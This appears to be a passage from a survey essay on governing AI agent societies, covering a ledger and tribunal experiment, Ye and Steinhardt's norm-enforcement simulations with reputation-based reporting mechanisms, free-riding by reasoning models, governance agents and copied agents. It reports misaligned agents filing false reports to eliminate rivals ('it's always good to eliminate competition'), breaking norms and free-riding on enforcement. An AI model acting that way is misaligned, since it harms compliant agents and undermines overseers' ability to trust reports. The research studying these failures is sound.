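To the objection that the ledger merely did what it was built to do, Marsden and colleagues reply that databases are also designed to stay consistent, yet still have to be tested under load. This defence works for the refusals, which the misled minds tested thousands of times, but not for false completions. All 2,581 of the language model's claims to have completed a duty were true, so the experiment showed that the model reported its work accurately but did not test whether the ledger would catch a false report.

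Marsden and colleagues also acknowledge a broader limit, which is that they damaged, replaced and misinformed the minds but never gave a capable agent a reason to look for a way around the ledger. A confused agent that repeats the same invalid act 900 times is much easier to stop than one that searches for an act the designers forgot to check.

The simulated ledger also has the advantage of direct access to the truth, whereas an auction house's ledger can show that money has reached the bank only if someone reports it. Other experiments in the same settlement show what can go wrong when an institution has to rely on evidence. A tribunal had to explain mine collapses, and in 107 cases where saboteurs had weakened the supports, it blamed an innocent cause or person 44 times. When each warning sign was changed to keep its previous reading as well, the tribunal could recognise a sudden alarm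 and examine the mine closely. False attributions fell to 4, although the inhabitants' minds had not changed.

When the researchers gradually removed these earlier readings, false attributions rose about tenfold. The tribunal still reached as many verdicts as before, so someone monitoring only its output would not have noticed the problem.

### When agents turn enforcement on their rivals

The Oracle uses only public market data, but many violations are discovered only if another agent reports them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) shows how agents can exploit this reliance on reports. It simulates marketers competing for attention on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake. Each setting has written norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and agents can report one another. An agent that is removed earns nothing for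 the rest of the 15 rounds.

Half the agents were good and half were bad. Some of the bad agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which was related to the simulations. Others were prompted to win at all costs, in some cases by misusing reports.

At first, any report removed the agent it named. The bad agents trained on unrelated data broke the norms more often than the good ones. In the social media and chatbot settings, they also filed many false reports, and one reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition". As a result, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, these bad agents reported mostly real violations, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

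Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms. Their score measures how well a mechanism removes violators while sparing compliant agents, and random removal would score 1. The middle column gives scores for the bad agents trained on unrelated data, and the last column gives the lowest score across all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

| What happens after a report | Social media / chatbots / fishing | Lowest score |
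|---|---|---|
| Naive: the target is out | 1.33 / 1.10 / 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked: the target is out if a small language model confirms the report | 1.89 / 1.89 / 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire: as Checked, but the reporter is out if the model rejects the report | 1.95 / 0.72 / 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote: a check takes place once reports from reliable enough agents add up | 2.30 / 1.41 / 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote: as RepVote, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 / 2.39 / 4.47 | 1.77 |

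Backfire did best against agents with explicit instructions to misuse reports, with a score of 6.83 in the chatbot setting. But it also removes good agents for honest mistakes. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. It calculates an agent's reputation from its v confirmed reports and f rejected ones:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's score, and the small model checks the target once that score reaches 2/3. Suppose an agent has filed five true and five false reports. With k = 3, its reputation is 7/53, or about 0.13, so it would take six reports from agents with that reputation to trigger a check. Under RepVote, where a false report counts no more than a true one, its reputation would be 0.54 and two reports would be enough.

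Under the formula, an agent that often files false reports loses influence. The number of violators the mechanism removes, however, depends on the agents and on the small model that checks the reports. These removal results come from simulations in which the bad agents did not try to fool that model. Another language model determined which agents had really broken a norm, and it agreed with a more expensive model on 81% to 89% of agents. The simulations also used a fixed population, whereas in an open auction an agent with a ruined reputation could register again and start at 2/3.

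Reporting cost the agents nothing in these simulations, but agents may leave enforcement to others when it is costly. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites experiments in which agents could pay to punish those who did not contribute to a common pool. Contribution rates were 69% to 94% for traditional language models but 27% to 63% for reasoning models, which explicitly reasoned their way to free-riding. One remedy is to pay agents to monitor one another, as in the artificial-currency scheme described earlier. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues fund such payments from usage fees instead of fines, which disposable agents can escape.

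### Governance agents and copied agents

An institution can also use language models as supervisors. Dong (2025), in *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments*, simulated a reinsurance company, which insures other insurers. A team of language-model agents interpreted and priced 500 synthetic contracts, while a governance agent looked for contradictions and broken rules and another agent referred difficult cases to people. Without these two agents, the error rate in interpreting contracts rose from 0.10 to 0.16, and the share of cases that needed a person rose from 0.18 to 0.27. A single model working alone had a lower error rate (0.14) than the unsupervised team, but needed a person for a larger share of cases (0.31) than either team.

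Dong also proves that replacing each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one makes any set of agents comply with the norms. This holds by construction and assumes that forbidden actions can be reliably identified. In the simulation, language models did some of the identifying, and they can make mistakes.

All these institutions assume that it is clear who the participants are. Software agents can be copied, and Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, show that the technical facts do not determine what a copy is. They describe an institution as a typed record of its positions, rights, duties, payments and other features. They then ran the same 64 route-planning tasks under three such records, with 16 original planners and 16 exact copies:

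- In one, each copy was a new supplier that owned its skill, did the work and received the payment.
- In another, a copy was only extra capacity. A temporary program did the work, and the original owner received the payment.
- In the third, a copy was a successor that shared its original's duties but not its money. Whichever of them did the work received the payment and discharged the duty for both.

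The planners found the same routes at the same times in all three runs, but the institutions recognised 40, 24 and 40 economic participants. Every task succeeded, so the simulation shows that software can represent and apply these distinctions, but it does not show which of them gives agents good incentives. An auction house would have to choose between them as soon as a fined buyer copied itself, because it could not determine from its logs whether the copy owed the fine.
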